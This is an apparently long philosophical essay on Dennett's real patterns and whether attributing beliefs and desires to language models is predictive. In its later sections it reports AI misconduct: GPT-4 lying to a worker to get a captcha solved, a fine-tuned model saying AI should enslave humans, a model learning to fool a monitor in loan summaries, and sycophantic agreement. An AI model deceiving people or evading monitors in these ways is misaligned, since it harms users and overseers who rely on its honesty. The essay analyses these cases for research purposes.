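Some readers of a draft took Dennett to mean that beliefs are real but cause nothing. He replied in a footnote that anyone who has found a predictive pattern of this kind has also found a causal power. His example is a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people there will read it and believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering.

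Prediction alone isn't enough for causation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle by hand doesn't affect the weather. Dennett also required the kind of test that Woodward and other interventionists later used, and the sign meets it because changing the sign affects the crowd.

The Game of Life supports this claim less strongly. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman argues that gliders and eaters are not genuine causes, because the mechanism that makes the game work is in whatever computer runs it. The sign avoids this difficulty because people can observe its effects without assuming anything about gliders.

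### Does a cheap description count for anything?

Dennett's reply assumes that saving effort is a reason to keep a description. In *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, Champagne (2013) thinks Churchland would reject this assumption, and that Dennett was uncharitable to call Churchland's view a hunch. On Champagne's reconstruction, Churchland wants an explanation without gaps, however many millennia it takes.

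Suppose someone describes a friend's situation in a text message. "She's sitting in the kitchen" is short, but nobody could work out her exact position from it. A list of the position and velocity of every particle in her body would be enormously long, but the recipient could in principle work out who and where she was. Champagne calls these the short and long routes to an explanation. Noise is a property of descriptions, not of matter, so strict materialists may think that a noisy description no longer describes the material world, and they won't accept convenience as a justification for using it.

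Champagne then objects that if simplifying were a fault, it would be a fault in every science, including neuroscience. Astronomers, for example, express their knowledge of planetary motion in Newton's laws, which describe the planets' positions far more briefly than a complete record would and leave out many details.

This is a good answer to someone who gives no weight to economy, but Churchland probably gave it some. He complained that folk psychology explains too little, and he hoped to replace it with better laws, which would also be compressed descriptions. He could agree that all science compresses and still say that folk psychology compresses badly.

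Don Ross, on whose work Champagne draws, restated Dennett's test in 2000 as two conditions:

1. From at least one physically possible point of view, one could use the pattern to predict further cases.
2. The pattern describes some structure more efficiently than a bit map, and from at least one such point of view there is something about the structure that one can't track without it.

The end of the second condition adds something to Dennett's test. Someone who follows only the cells in the Game of Life can predict each of them, but she can't say that the glider in one corner is the same one that was in the middle a minute ago. Wallace (2024) recalls in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* that Dennett made a related point about people in 1987. Alien scientists who could predict a human being atom by atom would still miss something if they didn't know that treating her as an agent allows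 much simpler predictions.

### Too many patterns

Some strange patterns pass Dennett's test. A frame of bars with 1 per cent noise could be described as "bars, but with black and white swapped in the fourth row", even though no row was swapped. This description is wrong about nearly all of the fourth row and about 1 per cent of the other dots, which comes to 10.8 per cent of the frame. By the formula above, listing the exceptions takes about 444 bits. Even with a slightly longer rule, the description is much shorter than 900 bits, so it passes.

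McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, takes this kind of objection as far as it will go. Any set of data E is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder:

E = A + R_A = B + R_B = C + R_C, and so on

Scientists regularly divide the same data in several ways. In measurements of sea height, oceanographers find a bulge at the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation, and broad hills and valleys, which they attribute to uneven gravity. They also find small local differences, such as one of about 20 centimetres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. An oceanographer who studies the bulge treats the rest as noise, but another may be studying that noise.

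McAllister thinks that neither of Dennett's standards, successful prediction and economy of description, can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Every pattern will turn up in new data with some amount of noise, so prediction could rule out a pattern only by limiting the noise allowed, and any limit would be arbitrary. Economy fails because one could leave the cause of a real pattern in place and change the other causes until a bogus pattern gave the shorter description. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

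Dennett has a reply to both points. The level at which predictions are no better than guesses is one limit on noise that is not arbitrary. A random arrangement of dots will disagree with a frame about half the time, so nobody can make money by betting on it, and it doesn't shorten the description of the frame. McAllister's argument about economy assumes that a pattern is real if something in the world caused it. Frame F has such a pattern, because the program used the rule for the bars before noise hid them. Dennett would not have accepted McAllister's assumption, because he found something contradictory in a pattern nobody could discern even in principle.

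Dennett never had the chance to answer McAllister. According to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), he planned to write a short response to every chapter of the book containing McAllister's essay, but he died before it was finished.

The frame with the swapped row is harder to dismiss, because that description does much better than chance. In 2007, James Ladyman and Ross proposed a stricter definition, on which a pattern isn't real if a simpler real pattern would yield the same predictions. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez also want to exclude redundant patterns but argue that this definition fails to do so. They base their own definition on the length of the shortest program that produces some data given another string as input. Roughly, a pattern is redundant if one can ignore it without losing any information about the data.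 Once Anna has told Ben about the plain bars, he learns nothing more about the frame from the swapped row.

A stricter definition creates a problem for defenders of folk psychology. If a pattern has to be indispensable to be real, a compact neuroscience that made all the same predictions might show that beliefs were never real, and not merely that people no longer need the word. Dennett's looser test avoids this problem, but it also counts the swapped row as a real pattern.

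Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks that critics who invent such "philosophically perverse patterns" expect too much of a definition, because a definition of a pattern should not by itself settle which examples to accept. This seems a fair defence of Dennett, who never claimed that beliefs are important merely because they pass his test. He also relied on how much work we save by attributing beliefs and how often the resulting predictions succeed.

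### The cost of the key

Tyler Millhouse has a different worry, about whether folk psychology compresses anything. Dennett observed that a high-level model is much simpler than a low-level one and inferred that it is a compressed version of the low-level facts. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work complicates this inference and undermines the usual case for real patterns.

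The chess machine shows one way the inference can go wrong. Ben can reprint a frame from the rule and the list of exceptions. But if Anna tells him that White will take the queen, he can't work out which cells will be on unless he also has a key for translating chess moves into cells. The key might be very long, and Dennett didn't include it when he compared the two descriptions. Nobody has such a key for people. "He will duck" is a short and useful prediction, but nobody can use it to work out which neurons will fire.

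Dennett could reply that folk psychology compresses facts about behaviour and was never meant to compress facts about neurons. This is reasonable and fits his view that one need not look inside the head. But it means that the huge saving in the chess example comes partly from leaving out detail.

In another 2021 paper, *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse proposed that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex an interpretation it requires, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary. He measures this complexity by the length of a program that could carry out the interpretation. The institute gives the example of researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that seemed to show the fish considering someone else's point of view. The researchers did this to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data.

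One can find almost any pattern in a brain or a computer with a complicated enough key, and his test would rule out many of the contrived ones. It would also make beliefs somewhat less independent of mechanism than Dennett wanted. Whether Anna has beliefs would depend partly on how long a program is needed to read them off from her brain, which nobody knows.

### Useful or real?

Many philosophers suspected Dennett of instrumentalism, the view that a theory can be a useful tool without being true. Fodor joked that instrumentalists "get all the goodness and suffer none of the pain". Dennett refused to call himself an instrumentalist or a realist because he thought his view was clearer than either label.

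Wallace, a philosopher of physics, shows that dismissing everything above the lowest level as a useful fiction would rule out much more than intentional patterns. Physicists could describe a small sealed box of water with about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, giving the position and velocity of every molecule, or as a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary from place to place. The list of molecules doesn't include a fluid. If it followed that there is no water in the box, there would be no molecules either, since physicists can describe those in terms of something deeper, and they don't yet know what the deepest level is. Wallace prefers to say that the fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of the molecules, and that it is real because physicists can explain and predict so much with it.

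However, he doubts that this settles what "real" means. A physicist who uses fluid dynamics works the same way whether or not she calls fluids real. Suñé and Martínez likewise say that writers on real patterns treat the word "real" with some caution.

This uncertainty does little to help an eliminativist. She claims that beliefs are like demons, and if they turn out to be like water, she is wrong whether or not philosophers can agree on what makes water real. She would do better to deny that beliefs are like water. Physicists have derived the equations for fluids from the behaviour of molecules, and in many cases their calculated values for quantities such as viscosity match measurements, but nobody has done anything comparable for beliefs and neurons.

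Ladyman argues that a real object in science shows up in several independent kinds of evidence, as atoms did in chemistry and physics. Gliders show up only as cells on a grid, which is one reason he considers the Game of Life a misleading model. If the only evidence for beliefs were that they help people predict behaviour, beliefs would resemble gliders more than atoms. Memory is better supported, because researchers can observe it in a mouse's behaviour and can also switch on some of the cells involved.

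## Whether belief talk about language models is a real pattern

Dennett was eighty when ChatGPT appeared, and most of what he later said about language models was a warning. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he admits that he had not expected them. He thought they would let anyone make "counterfeit people" and so destroy the trust that civilisation depends on. He also thought that software which copies itself accurately and mutates quickly will evolve, and he compared it to rats and pigeons, which live alongside people without anyone controlling their breeding. In the headline of The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), published the week after he died, he says that AI could signal the end of human civilisation.

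These warnings present the intentional stance as a weakness. Crooked Timber's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) quotes an essay in *The Atlantic* where Dennett wrote that people naturally take the stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, and that it is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". He showed how hard it is to resist when he told Tufts Now about a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4. In his version, the model apparently worked out that people were testing it, evaded their control, and lied about having poor eyesight so that someone would solve a captcha for it (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out). According to OpenAI's March 2023 report, outside testers had set the task, and when they prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. That passage includes the lie but doesn't mention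 the model working out that it was being tested. Dennett was retelling a magazine story, so he may not have added that belief himself.

In these pieces, Dennett neither argued nor denied that belief talk about language models picks out a real pattern. A counterfeit person is not a person, but he required much less of a believer than of a person. *AI Wellbeing* quotes his 1981 criterion, which counts any system as a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. The paper adds that he excluded thermometers by also requiring the intentional stance to explain the system better than the physical or design stance does. Other people can apply this test to language models, but the conclusions will be their own.

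### What the prediction costs

To produce one token, a model sends the text through all its layers, which researchers call a forward pass. This takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. For a reply of 300 tokens from a model with 70 billion weights, the total is

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 300 ≈ 4 × 10¹³

A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 1.3 million years to calculate the model's reply, while the bystander who says "it will agree, because it wants to please" needs about a second. The first figure leaves out the operations needed to process the conversation, and many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, but neither changes the comparison much.

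The bystander's prediction takes little effort partly because she predicts only whether the assistant will agree, whereas the forward passes give all 300 tokens. Someone who wanted to know only that could stop the calculation once the tokens showed whether it agreed, perhaps after five, but this would still take 7 × 10¹¹ operations. Her prediction also takes little effort because she needs no new theory. As Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing?*, such predictions rest on generalisations that people use without stating them. She learned hers as a child, and they work for arithmetic, compliments and dinner invitations alike.

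But the comparison counts every operation in the machine and none in her brain, which does a lot of work she doesn't notice. Dennett's argument depends on how much effort a prediction takes for the person making it, and a computer can make the long calculation easy for her too.

### Running a copy

Anyone who has a language model's weights can predict its reply by running a second copy on the same text, which may take a few seconds, whereas nobody can predict a person's next move by calculating what each neuron will do. An exact prediction also requires any hidden instructions from the developer and the random numbers used to pick each token, and even then small differences in how two machines do the arithmetic can change a word. Without the random numbers, the second copy gives only probabilities, but they are the correct ones.

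Dennett's argument that belief talk makes prediction easier therefore fails for a model's single reply to a known message. The complete low-level method is more accurate than the bystander's and takes hardly more effort for someone with the right computer.

Running a copy of the assistant predicts its output but doesn't explain it mechanistically. Suppose Anna had a perfect duplicate, and Ben could put the duplicate in any situation an hour before Anna got there. He would always know what she was about to do, but he might not know why. Similarly, when a copy of the assistant prints 54, the cause could be the user's opinion, the mere presence of the number, or bad arithmetic. An engineer would have to intervene on the copy or vary its input to find out which.

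A run also covers only one message, so it doesn't give a generalisation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Developers have to decide whether to release an assistant before they know what its users will type, so they need a claim about a whole class of messages, such as all those in which someone wants a wrong answer confirmed.

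jacktlab's *Efficient parrots need "understanding"* retells a thought experiment of Dennett's in which scientists find two black boxes joined by a wire. Pressing button α on the first box always makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button β always makes a green one flash. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits down the wire, and the strings vary from press to press. The boxes contain millions of circuits doing calculations that nobody can follow. In Dennett's solution, each box holds a large store of information about the world. Button α makes the first box send a sentence that it counts as true, and button β makes it send one that it counts as false. The second box decodes the sentence and checks it against its own store. The scientists could simulate the circuits and predict the light for any string without ever discovering what the strings that turn on the red light have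 in common.

Belief talk still predicts general patterns of behaviour with less computation than the list of weights, but a statistical rule about behaviour is an alternative that Dennett seldom discussed. The engineer could run a thousand copies on a thousand messages and report that the assistant gives way in, say, seven cases out of ten when a user states an opinion. This rule is a more serious competitor than the list of weights because it is short, covers messages nobody has tried, and doesn't mention beliefs or wants. "Wants to please" improves on the rule only by predicting things it doesn't cover. For example, it implies that the assistant will praise a bad poem if the user wrote it, become stricter on hearing that a rival did, and stay silent about a mistake the user would rather not know about. Experiments can test whether these predictions are true.

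### Evidence that the attributions predict

People who treat ChatGPT as a helpful and honest assistant with matching beliefs and goals can usually predict roughly what it will say. Shevlin presents this success as a straightforward argument for attributing mental states to models, and compares it with Fodor's argument about people. Fodor wrote that there was no reason to suppose the success of common-sense psychology is "obtained by cheating". There is such a reason for language models, since they learned from text written by people who do have beliefs. The observation is also too general to show that belief talk works better than the engineer's rule, because Shevlin doesn't specify which predictions succeeded and which failed.

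Research on stable preferences is more precise. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made language models choose between pairs of outcomes, each described in a short text. They then tried to assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. No such numbers can fit the choices of a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers found that these cycles became rare as models grew larger, falling below 1 per cent in the largest.

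Dennett had this sort of economy in mind when he defined a real pattern. Among 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so 500 numbers could replace a list of choices about 250 times as long. But the choices were mostly answers to survey questions, and a desire should also guide what a system does. When Mazeika and colleagues gave the models more open-ended decisions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest utility in just over 60 per cent of cases, which leaves a lot of noise. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also found, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), that the cultural preferences models express can change with the format of the question.

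Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result about character traits in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained security holes and did not mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. They trained a second version on the same code, but with requests in which the user explained that it was for a computer security class, and that version showed no such change.

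The control makes this useful as evidence. The two versions learned to write the same code, so a rule about code can't explain why only one of them behaved maliciously. The difference is easy to state in mental terms, since one set of examples looks like the work of someone who wants to harm the user and the other like the work of someone who wants to help a teacher. But the researchers found the effect by accident and supplied this explanation afterwards, so it doesn't yet show much about whether mental descriptions can predict what a model will do.

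Games offer another test. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a 2024 experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. After ChatGPT running on the older GPT-3.5 had played the responder, it made higher offers as the proposer. The GPT-4 version did not change its offers, but after playing the proposer it accepted lower offers as the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can use game theory with other agents. One could also read the first result as the model learning what the responder's position is like, but the two versions changed in different roles, which suggests that no single attribution covers both.

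In longer tasks, there is more behavior for belief and desire to explain. *AI Wellbeing* describes Smallville, a simulated village inhabited by language agents. One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, and the party gradually took shape. Without reference to the goal, the agent's conversations that day would look unrelated. But the goal was written in English in a file that the program fed to the model, so an engineer could have read it instead of inferring it.

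The coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss are harder to dismiss, because the user supplies only the overall goal. The agent breaks it into smaller goals, writes code across several files, runs tests and changes its plan when they fail. To predict what the agent will do after a failed test, an observer asks which part of the program it thinks is broken and expects it to work on that part. If the agent has misread the error message, it will edit the wrong file, and the observer can predict that too. No one could list in advance every fault an agent might meet, so a rule drawn from past runs would have to be something like "it edits whatever it thinks is broken", which is a rule about beliefs.

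Attributions of belief to language models may succeed because they are so easy to adjust. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a post in memory of Dennett, argues that experimenters already use intentional vocabulary everywhere and lack only a theoretical framework to justify it. A comment on the post says that a stance has many little variables, which people will fill in as they learn what works for language models. Filling in a variable after seeing the results makes the stance fit them better but predict less. Ella's interpreter made this mistake when he kept inventing odd beliefs to rescue his predictions. Experimenters can avoid it by specifying the attribution before the run.

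### When a prompt changes the belief

The bystander says that the assistant "knows better" because it answered 56 in another conversation. She assumes that it still believes what it believed there. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption can be false. They examine how to test a method for detecting AI systems that deceive on purpose. Such a test needs some examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. They think researchers don't have these examples, because labelling one requires knowing what the model believed and wanted.

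In one experiment, they told Google's model Gemini, in the instructions that precede a conversation, that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then said that it was Qwen. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without giving it convincing evidence or using prompts similar to those people use to break a model's safeguards. They rejected the explanation that Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They conclude that the instructions had changed the model's belief about what it was, so its answer, though false, was honest.

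Prompts from MASK, a published test of whether models lie, gave the opposite result. One casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified papers under the White House after a break-in, and the president asks whether the papers are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the reply as a scene, describing the agent's ramrod posture and eyes locked on the president's. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it often answered "an AI safety researcher". Telling it to stop role-playing nearly always restored its usual identity. Like an actor, a model that treats the prompt as fiction is not trying to make anyone believe something false.

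The user's "I think 7 × 8 is 54" might leave the assistant's belief unchanged but give the assistant a reason to hide it, as the bystander supposes. Or it might act like the Qwen prompt and change the belief for the length of the conversation, so that the assistant has no better answer to hide. Asking "What is it really?" would not settle which had happened, because a model that was pretending would give the same reply as one that had changed its mind. A truth probe might help, but it would need the tests described earlier.

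Wants are no easier to identify. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape and an opossum by reflex, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects the other player to think. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, falls somewhere in between. It may want its owner to believe something, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that suggests a learned habit.

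Smith and colleagues give a similar case from machine learning. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which fooled the monitor. Smith and colleagues think that in such a narrow setting this behaviour is more likely to be a reflex than a plan.

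Another example seems to require attributing two wants to a model at once. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's smaller model Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, but then added that it had done so to disrupt the user's goal. Because of that disclosure, the wrong answer no longer looks like deception. Smith and colleagues, using quotation marks, write that Gemma "wanted" to refuse and also "wanted" to give a single letter.

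They are sceptical about labels, but they do not conclude that belief talk is empty. To find out whether Gemini was lying, they varied the prompt and asked which belief made sense of all the answers. This is the intentional stance, used with unusual care. Their results count against a less careful use of it, in which someone infers a belief from one conversation and assumes it holds in the next. A pattern that holds only in certain contexts compresses the data less, because its description has to list those contexts.

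### An open verdict on action

Philosophers who agree with Dennett that behaviour makes someone a believer will ask whether a model's outputs are consistent enough to count as pursuing goals. Goldstein and Levinstein quote a precise definition from Robert Stalnaker, who says that someone desires an outcome if she is inclined to do what would normally produce it if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she is inclined to do what would normally get her what she wants if that belief and her others were true. Each is defined in terms of the other, so a model can't have one without the other, and an assistant that only printed 56 when asked would have neither.

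They dismiss the objection that a program which produces text can't really act. Some models control robot arms, and a person who could only send messages would still have beliefs and desires.

Their doubts about agents are more serious. The user sets an agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of the last, and behaviour comes from several sources (the original text, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's) with no clear order among them. But employees also take their goals from someone else, and we still say they want to finish the job. The amnesic patient H.M. still had beliefs and wishes, although he kept most of what he had learned before his operation, much as a model keeps its weights. The mixture of sources matters most, because it might leave the agent without coherent goals.

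Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. Rewording a question slightly can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as one agent pursuing one goal. They offer two replies. Each session may be a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. Or the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it is not saying what it believes.

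The second reply turns the bystander's explanation into a general theory. Almost any answer will please someone, so a defender could explain whatever the assistant did by saying that it had misjudged the user. The theory makes predictions only if we specify beforehand what would please this user, as in the message about the brother's bet. The first reply is safer but supports far fewer predictions. If every conversation has its own agent, the bystander can predict the rest of this conversation from its beginning but has no reason to expect the same behavior in the next one.

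Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They are confident that models have internal representations of the world, but much less sure that models have the dispositions to act that belief and desire require. They would like to see how much a model's strategy in games changes with the prompt. This seems the right experiment, because it would measure how much of a model's behaviour a single attribution of belief or desire can cover.

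### Network, assistant or role

When someone says "it wants to please", "it" might refer to the network, the assistant that a company trained the network to be, or a role the network is playing in one conversation. These readings lead to different predictions.

| What wants to please | What one would expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network | It shows up in any character the network plays | It disappears when the network plays a strict examiner |
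| The trained assistant | It shows up in ordinary conversations on any subject | It comes and goes with the wording of the question |
| A role in this conversation | It lasts until someone changes the role | It is just as strong in a new conversation without that role |

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds defended the last reading in *Role play with large language models*. They suggested treating a chatbot's words as those of a character, so that people can use folk psychology to follow the conversation without supposing that the machine is like a human being. Their example was the game of twenty questions, in which a human player thinks of an object at the start and then answers truthfully. A chatbot may play a character who has an object in mind, although the underlying system has not settled on one. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the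 reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

One can do the same with the multiplication example. If the assistant produced its reply a hundred times and said 54 in nearly all of them, "it wants to please" would describe something steady. If it said 54 in half and corrected the user in the other half, the attribution would describe only whichever character was sampled at random.

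In 2024 Shanahan still recommended the intentional stance as a loose way of following a chatbot's conversation, and he is cautious about what underlies the role the chatbot plays. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* therefore directs its objections at a stronger view, which Shevlin calls "mere roleplay". On this view, mental talk about models is useful but never literally true.

Shevlin objects that few people could keep this attitude up in practice. A reader of a novel easily remembers that the heroine doesn't exist. Companion apps such as Replika make that distance harder to keep, because they use the first person, emotional language and routines for building a relationship, and the user would have to resist these constantly. This is a good reason to doubt that role-play could serve as advice to the public, but it doesn't affect whether the view is true.

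His theoretical objection does. When an actor plays an angry man, the anger isn't real, but the actor's real intention to seem angry explains the performance. Folk psychology works for fictional characters because authors and actors with real minds work out what such people would do. If there is no mind behind the chatbot's role, we need another explanation for why folk psychology predicts its behavior.

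A defender can answer that models piece together familiar patterns from human text. Shevlin compares this with exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only part of what came before. The result often makes sense although no one planned it. He thinks the comparison suits models trained only to predict text, which drift between voices and personalities. The writer Erik Hoel said that talking to an early one was like talking to a "mad god", whereas ChatGPT is like a "celestial bureaucrat". Shevlin finds it harder to see how recombining text could explain a trained assistant that keeps one character while it looks at a user's photographs, searches the web and works with other programs.

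His argument shows that something has to keep track of the character's situation and work out what it would do next, but not that this something has desires of its own. The network might represent what a helpful assistant would want without wanting anything, just as a weather model represents storms without producing any. Dennett could accept that, since for him the pattern in the behaviour is enough and no second believer is needed behind it. On his view, the best answer to "what wants to please?" is whichever reading in the table supports the most reliable predictions, which is probably the middle one for a trained assistant in ordinary use.

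### Minimal cognitive agents

Shevlin proposes that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He asks the reader to imagine aliens with cities, art and politics whose bodies are so unlike ours that they have no hunger, pain or moods we could recognise. We would have to invent new words for much of the aliens' mental life, but it is harder to imagine making sense of their actions without some rough notion of what they believed and wanted.

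Whether such a notion counts as *the* notion of belief depends on what we want to classify. Vertebrate eyes detect light with one kind of cell, and the eyes of insects and molluscs use another with the opposite electrical response. A biologist studying vertebrate vision will treat the first kind as essential, but one studying vision in all animals will not. Likewise, some psychologists define human belief by features such as the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and language models are unlikely to meet that definition. Shevlin suggests looking for a broader kind that covers both humans and language models.

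He also wants to replace the question of whether a model has beliefs with several questions of degree: how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much feeling goes with it. Human beliefs already vary in these ways. People hold political convictions for years and defend them angrily, while a belief about where one's glasses are lasts until one finds them. Patients with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet they often don't ask where the real one has gone. The philosopher Andy Egan describes such states as halfway between belief and imagination. A model's beliefs would combine readily with other information but involve little feeling. Many would also be short-lived, since what the model picks up from a user is usually lost when the conversation ends.

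This proposal separates language models from chess computers, whose "beliefs" concern one game and combine with nothing outside it. It is also hard to refute. Every system has some position on every scale, so a critic can't show that a model falls short of belief, only that it is further from the human case than someone claimed. An eliminativist might welcome the proposal as the first step in kind dissolution, since researchers who have a score for each feature may find that they no longer need the word "belief". In the multiplication case, the scores would be more informative than the word, because the bystander would learn from them that the assistant uses 56 to work out areas but gives it up at the first sign of disagreement.

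### Trained to fit the words

Predictions from belief and desire may keep working on assistants because developers describe the behavior they want in these terms, then train the assistant until it behaves that way. This reason doesn't apply to chess machines or rivers. Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021 that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should act, says they should not be sycophantic. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 says Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, with an exception for role-play.

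In a common form of training, people or other models compare several replies and judge which is better by such standards. The program then adjusts the weights to make replies like the preferred ones more probable. The judges assess whether a reply is honest without looking at activations, so the training favours whatever internal arrangement produces replies that seem honest to a reader. After enough of this training, "it will try to answer honestly" should be a good prediction, and it would remain one even if we had a full account of the mechanism. As some evidence that this works, Smith and colleagues remark that researchers have historically found it difficult to make the standard assistant character deceive anyone, which is why so many tests use fictional scenarios.

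But the training can only reward what the judges notice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with them to a correct one. Judges with this preference will partly reward agreement even when they try to reward honesty, which may explain the assistant that says 54. Its developers produced a system that fits a different mental description from the one they intended. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, whom Goldstein and Levinstein cite, goes further and argues that current methods create shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, without any real weighing of norms. If he is right, a developer's document describes the assistant well in situations the training covered but may not in others.

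An eliminativist could say that none of this makes belief talk true, just as training a robot to behave as though demons possessed it would not make demons real. The comparison is weak because a demon is supposed to be a separate being that causes the behaviour, and on Dennett's view a belief is not. On his view, a system has beliefs if it reliably behaves as a believer would across enough situations. Someone who thinks belief requires more, such as an inner state of the right kind, will not be satisfied by training based only on replies.

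### Holding to account and giving instructions

Some philosophers think that the main purpose of folk psychology is to shape behavior rather than predict it. Victoria McGeer, in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007), argues that people use it to regulate themselves and one another. If a child says that she wants to share and then keeps all the sweets, others will object. She learns to act as someone with that desire should, or to stop claiming it. On her view, people can be predicted from their beliefs and desires because they have spent their lives learning to act in keeping with them. Tadeusz Zawidzki develops a related idea in *Mindshaping* (2013), arguing that imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms make members of a group alike enough to understand one another, and that skilled mind-reading depends on this prior shaping.

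If they are right about people, Churchland overlooks part of folk psychology's purpose in complaining that it explains little. A neuroscientist might be able to predict from Anna's brain that she would break a promise, but that prediction would not replace saying "But you promised", which gives Anna a reason to keep her promise.

Developers who train an assistant to fit the description "honest" are shaping it somewhat as McGeer describes, except that the assistant takes little part. A person who is caught flattering can feel ashamed, apologise and try not to do it again. If an assistant agrees that 7 × 8 is 54 and the user then objects, it may apologise and correct itself, but its weights stay the same. Until the company corrects the model, it will probably agree with the next user who proposes 54.

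Blaming an assistant changes nothing in it once the conversation is over, so responsibility has to fall on the people who trained it and those who use it. Describing what went wrong will still require mental words. Shevlin points out that many ethical and legal concepts, such as deceit and manipulation, are built on intention, and that courts and regulators may have to decide whether a model engaged in either even if nobody treats it as a legal person. He thinks these labels are appropriate when they follow stable patterns across contexts, not one odd exchange. A judge could not determine from a complete list of the activations behind a false statement whether it was an honest mistake or fraud.

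People use mental vocabulary to criticise AI assistants and, more commonly, to instruct them. Users tell an assistant "Don't just agree with me" or "Assume that I want the truth", and an engineer with perfect mechanistic knowledge might still find this the easiest way to change its behaviour for an afternoon. Both uses would survive if mechanistic methods came to predict the assistant better than belief and desire do, but not if belief and desire stopped predicting it at all. Telling an assistant to be honest has a point only if it then behaves more like an honest speaker, and calling it deceptive is fair only if the charge fits its behaviour beyond the sentence that prompted the charge.

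## Whether interpretability research is dropping mental terms or absorbing them

An eliminativist can accept that attributing beliefs to language models helps predict much of what they do today and still expect researchers to stop attributing them once they have a complete mechanistic account. That expectation is right only if such an account arrives and contains no mental terms. Neither looks safe to assume at present, because interpretability researchers can explain only part of what a model does, and they describe some of their best results with words such as "planning" and "thoughts".

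### How a model finds its rhyme

A model that writes rhyming verse has to end a line on a word that both rhymes and makes sense. Because it produces one token at a time, it might start the line and select a rhyming word only at the end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, worked this way.

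*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them perform several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model", which imitates parts of the original using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to something a person can name. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features and whose arrows show how strongly each one affects the others. They remove the nodes that make little difference and group the rest by hand.

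The imitation is imperfect. The researchers fill the gap between the two models with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and they copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they turn groups of features up or down in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

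In the best-known case, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". According to the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated these word features, which later made "rabbit" more likely as the last word. When the researchers suppressed the word features at the line break and added one for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

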